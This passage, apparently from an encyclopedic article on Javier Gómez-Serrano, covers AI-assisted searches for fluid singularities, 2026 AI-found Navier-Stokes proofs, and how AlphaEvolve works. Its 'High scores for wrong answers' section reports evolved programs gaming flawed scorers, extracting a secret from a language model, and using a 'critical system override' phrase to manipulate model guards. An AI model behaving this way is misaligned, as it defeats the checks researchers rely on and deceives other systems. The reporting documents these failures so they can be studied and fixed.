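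In the Boussinesq formula, $\lambda_n$ falls towards 1 as $n$ grows, whereas the ordinary viscosity in the Navier-Stokes equations requires a rate below −1/2. If the pattern continues, no profile in this family would persist with that viscosity, however unstable it is. The team needed a different family, in a fluid without walls, and called finding one a key remaining challenge.

#### What the team had and had not proved

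The paper does not prove that any of the new singularities exist. Its profiles are candidates for a later computer-assisted proof, and the authors claim the precision needed for such a proof only for the two most accurate CCF profiles. They were still preparing a proof for the first unstable one.

Some press reports said more than that. Even Scientific American, which made clear that a proof might take years, wrote that the fluid's speed appeared infinite at a point near the wall. In these Boussinesq profiles, the speed stays finite while the gradient becomes infinite.

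The same article reported a more serious difficulty for the plan. In February 2026 Vlad Vicol and two other mathematicians showed that practically any Euler singularity with symmetry about an axis would not carry over to Navier-Stokes. The DeepMind searches relied on that symmetry to make the calculations manageable. Vicol thought the team might still find an Euler singularity without walls, which he said would be "an incredible achievement".

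### How others settled the question

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been building singularities without computers. They start with a smooth forced flow and add a small ripple much finer than anything already in it. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, as Tao (2026) explains, until the ripple dominates the flow just before the singularity and can amplify a still finer one. In the limit, the flow becomes singular. But each ripple requires a little extra force, and in their work on the Euler equations the total force was not smooth enough for the Clay problem.

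On September 7, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Buckmaster released a proof that Euler flow can blow up under a smooth force. They wrote it with extensive help from AI and checked it in Lean. The next day, OpenAI announced its proof of blowup for forced Navier-Stokes. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a vortex that narrows as it speeds up, surrounded by ever finer pulses that cancel the part of the force that would become infinite. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not match this written argument. This criticism applies to the written version, since Lean checks the formal proof independently.

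According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI says that a rumour prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. However, it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

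The forced case also drew a mathematical objection, that it is a loophole, because most people had wanted to know what a fluid does without an external force. On November 20, Tao (2026) reported proofs without a force for both equations, each with a Lean formalization, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote the Euler proof, which people can read. Alpöge and Buckmaster produced the Navier-Stokes proof. Its strategy is clear, but it still needs a proper write-up.

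The two September proofs did not use neural-network profiles. The unforced Navier-Stokes proof is closer to Gómez-Serrano's approach because it starts from a numerical solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao does not say whether a neural network computed the numerical solution.

Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), at the California Institute of Technology, continued the search with PINNs. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* presents a candidate singularity for unforced Euler flow without walls, the case the DeepMind team had been aiming for. The candidate's width shrinks like the square root of the time left before the singularity, so viscosity would not be negligible and the same profile could not work for Navier-Stokes. The group has not yet proved that a true solution stays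 close to the candidate, and Tao (2026) warned that such a proof may take enormous computational and theoretical effort.

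## AlphaEvolve and his views on AI in mathematics

Each neural network in the singularity search approximates the solution of one equation, whereas AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's language model Gemini, can attempt almost any problem whose answers a computer can score. Gómez-Serrano began working on AlphaEvolve at the end of January 2025, in his second project with Google DeepMind. He worked with Tao and two mathematicians then at DeepMind, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner. That November, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, mainly from analysis, combinatorics and geometry, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

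### How AlphaEvolve works

Suppose we want to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. A standard method starts with a random network, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that help. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws the network:

1. The user writes a scoring program, a simple starting program and a prompt that describes the problem and may include advice.
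2. The language model receives some of the best programs so far and proposes altered versions.
3. The scoring program runs each new version for a limited time and gives it a number. Here that could be the number of lines, minus a penalty for every triangle or loop of four.
4. The programs with the highest scores go into the next round, and steps 2 to 4 repeat. Thousands of proposals are usually enough.

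Many of the best mathematical objects, including the best network for this problem, can be described by a short program. Changing a network one line at a time often leads to an irregular network that no further small change improves. Short programs rarely produce such networks, so searching among programs may be less likely to get stuck.

The team used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In "search mode", it evolves programs that search for good mathematical objects. Each program gets perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored by the best object it finds. Calling the language model is slow and expensive, but a single call can produce a program that tests millions of candidates cheaply. The search produces one good object, such as a tight packing of 11 cubes, but the programs that found it are often too complicated to show why it is good.

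In "generalizer mode", the program must produce a good object for every size of the problem, and its score is an average over many sizes. The result can be a general formula. For a stack of $n$ identical blocks leaning over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve found the known best overhang, $\frac12\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)$ block lengths, in only one or two rounds. But a program may work only for the sizes used in scoring. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the scoring used only grids whose side length was a perfect square, and one resulting program was optimal for all of those but unreliable for other sizes.

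AlphaEvolve produces examples but doesn't prove that no better example exists. In one case the authors combined it with two other Google systems to prove that a construction worked. The problem was to find small sets of points in a finite version of space that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, Deep Think derived and proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the authors checked them by hand.

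### Sums and differences

One of the 67 problems compares sums with differences. Take the set $U = \{0, 1, 3\}$. Adding two of its elements, or one element to itself, gives six different results: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Subtracting gives seven, the whole numbers from −3 to 3. Subtraction tends to give more results because swapping two different numbers changes their difference but not their sum.

How large can this advantage get? Write $|A|$ for the number of elements in a set $A$. Mathematicians want the largest exponent $C$ for which there are arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers $A$ and $B$ with at most about $|A|$ different sums and at least about $|A|^C$ different differences, where "about" allows a constant factor. They know that $C$ is at most 4/3. For lower bounds, they can use any single set $U$ of non-negative whole numbers that contains 0, because

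$$C \ge 1 + \frac{\log\big(|U-U|\,/\,|U+U|\big)}{\log(2\max U + 1)},$$

provided that $|U-U|$ is at most $2\max U+1$. Here $U+U$ is the set of sums and $U-U$ the set of differences. For $\{0,1,3\}$ the bound is $1 + \log(7/6)/\log 7$, or about 1.079.

This suits search mode because the right-hand side can serve as the score and one good set is enough. AlphaEvolve raised the best bound from 1.14465 to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers and, in a longer run, to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. After DeepMind released these results, other mathematicians used methods closer to the older constructions to reach 1.173050 and then 1.173077, a slightly larger total gain than AlphaEvolve's.

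AlphaEvolve improved on the known bound in one of two similar problems but fell short of it in the other. For an exponent that measures how far sums can outnumber differences, it raised the lower bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 without any hints. For the other exponent, mathematicians already had a bound of 1.2715 from a many-dimensional version of a triangle. AlphaEvolve did not find that construction within a few hours and reached only about 1.21.

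### Results on the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Some of the problems already had a proven best answer, so for those a match was the best possible result. In one of the improvements, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592.

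Tao told Quanta that AI's results in mathematics are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The 67-problem study avoids this selective reporting by including even problems that the team tried only briefly.

Gómez-Serrano and his co-authors conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team got comparable results in "a day or two" in fields where they were not experts. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that AlphaEvolve helped to solve problems posed by Paul Erdős and improved bounds on Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable patterns in networks.

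#### How much expert advice helped

Gómez-Serrano and his coauthors found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one test it had to build a long sequence of +1s and −1s. The running total had to stay between −2 and 2, whether one added every term, every second term, every third term, and so on. Without advice, progress slowed at a length of 200. When they suggested a sequence in which the term at position $nm$ is roughly the product of the terms at $n$ and $m$, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

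Advice helped more with a problem about choosing points on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Wagner and three other mathematicians had earlier found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but hadn't found them in months of trying. The team told AlphaEvolve that good solutions are probably nearly symmetric, with most points close to the edge, and it found 112 in a few days. In another problem, just telling it that a better construction existed led to a large improvement. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that encouragement such as "You can do this" also seemed to help, but "we don't know why."

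### High scores for wrong answers

If a scoring program has a flaw, exploiting it may be the easiest way to get a high score. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon", and it affected the first problem they tried. They wanted a function for which certain integrals are large, and the scoring program approximated the integrals. AlphaEvolve produced very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the approximation was badly wrong for them. Georgiev and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, but say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width, an approach that had worked on similar problems.

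They did repair the scoring in a problem about the smallest number of triangles a network can have, given its number of connections. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, which the scoring program plotted as points, with the density of connections on one axis and the density of triangles on the other. The program then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true boundary arches upwards in places, so a straight line there passes through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and got an area below the theoretical minimum. They replaced the straight lines with a bound they could prove, and the results then approached the correct curve. They had noticed the mistake because the answer was already known, and it would have been harder to spot in an open problem.

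Language models introduced another weakness. In a guessing game, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. After a while, the programs asked questions worded so that the model sometimes revealed it. Gómez-Serrano and his coauthors then allowed the model to answer only "yes" or "no". This worked better, although many of its answers were wrong.

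They also tried a logic puzzle in which language models played three guards, one of whom always lies. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions, so it won an average of $83 out of a possible $110. It eventually won $110 every time by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth.

The team sometimes guarded against such errors with the kind of rigorous calculation that Gómez-Serrano had used for fluids. For one problem they wrote a slower scoring program that used exact fractions, because rounding allowed false solutions. They also proposed using a fixed-point argument to prove that exact solutions exist near some of AlphaEvolve's approximate ones, but left that for later.

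### What he has said about AI, and what happened next

In a June 2025 interview, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Gómez-Serrano predicted that AI tools would deliver in a few days results that took one or two years at the time. He expected this to change how at least part of the community does mathematics, starting with areas that deal in concrete numbers. "This isn't about humans versus machines," he said. He advised young mathematicians to keep an open mind because they had a chance to help define how people will do mathematics. SOMMa, an alliance of Spanish research centres, also published the interview.

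Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that by April 2026 he was using AI for about two-thirds of his working time. That August he told Brown University that some people find AI "scary or threatening" but that he finds it "genuinely exciting", because it can "enhance the research capabilities of anyone". He added that people still have to check its output rigorously.

He also said that the AlphaEvolve team had been "solving or making progress on about one problem every other day". That is about right if matching a known result counts as progress. The team tried 67 problems between late January and late May 2025, or one every 1.8 days, and improved on a known result about every five days. By August 2026 he considered the team's 2025 pace "fairly slow compared to now".

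His 2025 prediction about speed held up well. In *A year of work by two Spanish mathematicians versus 88 hours*, Fernández de Lis (2026) compared the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the OpenAI run that settled the forced Navier-Stokes problem. The comparison is uneven because the AI built on the pair's research and the run cost 15 million euros.

He was more cautious about Navier-Stokes itself. Brown's profile of August 26, 2026 reported that he did not expect a definitive answer overnight, and that proving a candidate from his neural networks could take years. OpenAI released its proof 13 days later. The estimate applied only to his own method, and OpenAI used a different one, so the proof doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. But the profile was written on the assumption that mathematicians would have to do the proving, and OpenAI's agents did that too. The AlphaEvolve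 study had come closer to what happened by describing a possible future system that would find a candidate and then write a Lean proof without help.

### Will mathematicians still be needed?

Gómez-Serrano's view that people must check AI's work now looks weaker than it did in August 2026. A person doesn't need to check a Lean proof line by line. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, but that usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

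The case that AI needs human ideas is stronger. El País's headline about Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa includes the quotation "Without our idea, AI wouldn't have solved it", and their method was the basis of the proof. AlphaEvolve's better results with expert advice also support this case. However, the pair had already done their part, and the agents needed only 88 hours for the rest. Mathematicians may therefore remain essential for their ideas without working alongside the AI, which is a smaller role than in the collaboration Gómez-Serrano describes. According to Fernández de Lis, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa both think the achievement will radically change mathematics.

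It has also raised the question of who deserves credit. In Europa Press' *Luis Martínez Zoroa, clave en la resolución de uno de los Problemas* (2026), Martínez-Zoroa said that plagiarism "would be a very strong word" for what had happened. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, faced the question when he and two colleagues got the central idea for a proof while using a version of Gemini. "Is it due to us? Is it due to the model?" he asked in Quanta Magazine.

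Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, is more worried about understanding. He told Quanta that mathematicians who rely on AI risk losing their direct experience of it. Gómez-Serrano acknowledged part of this problem in the June 2025 interview, saying that mathematicians did not yet fully know how to turn the structure in an AI's solution into intuition.

In October 2025 Wagner ran AlphaEvolve overnight for Jordan Ellenberg and four other mathematicians, who were studying the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. It produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg realised that the code simplified to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. By analysing those lines, the group discovered large many-dimensional cubes among the shuffles, although they had asked AlphaEvolve for something else.
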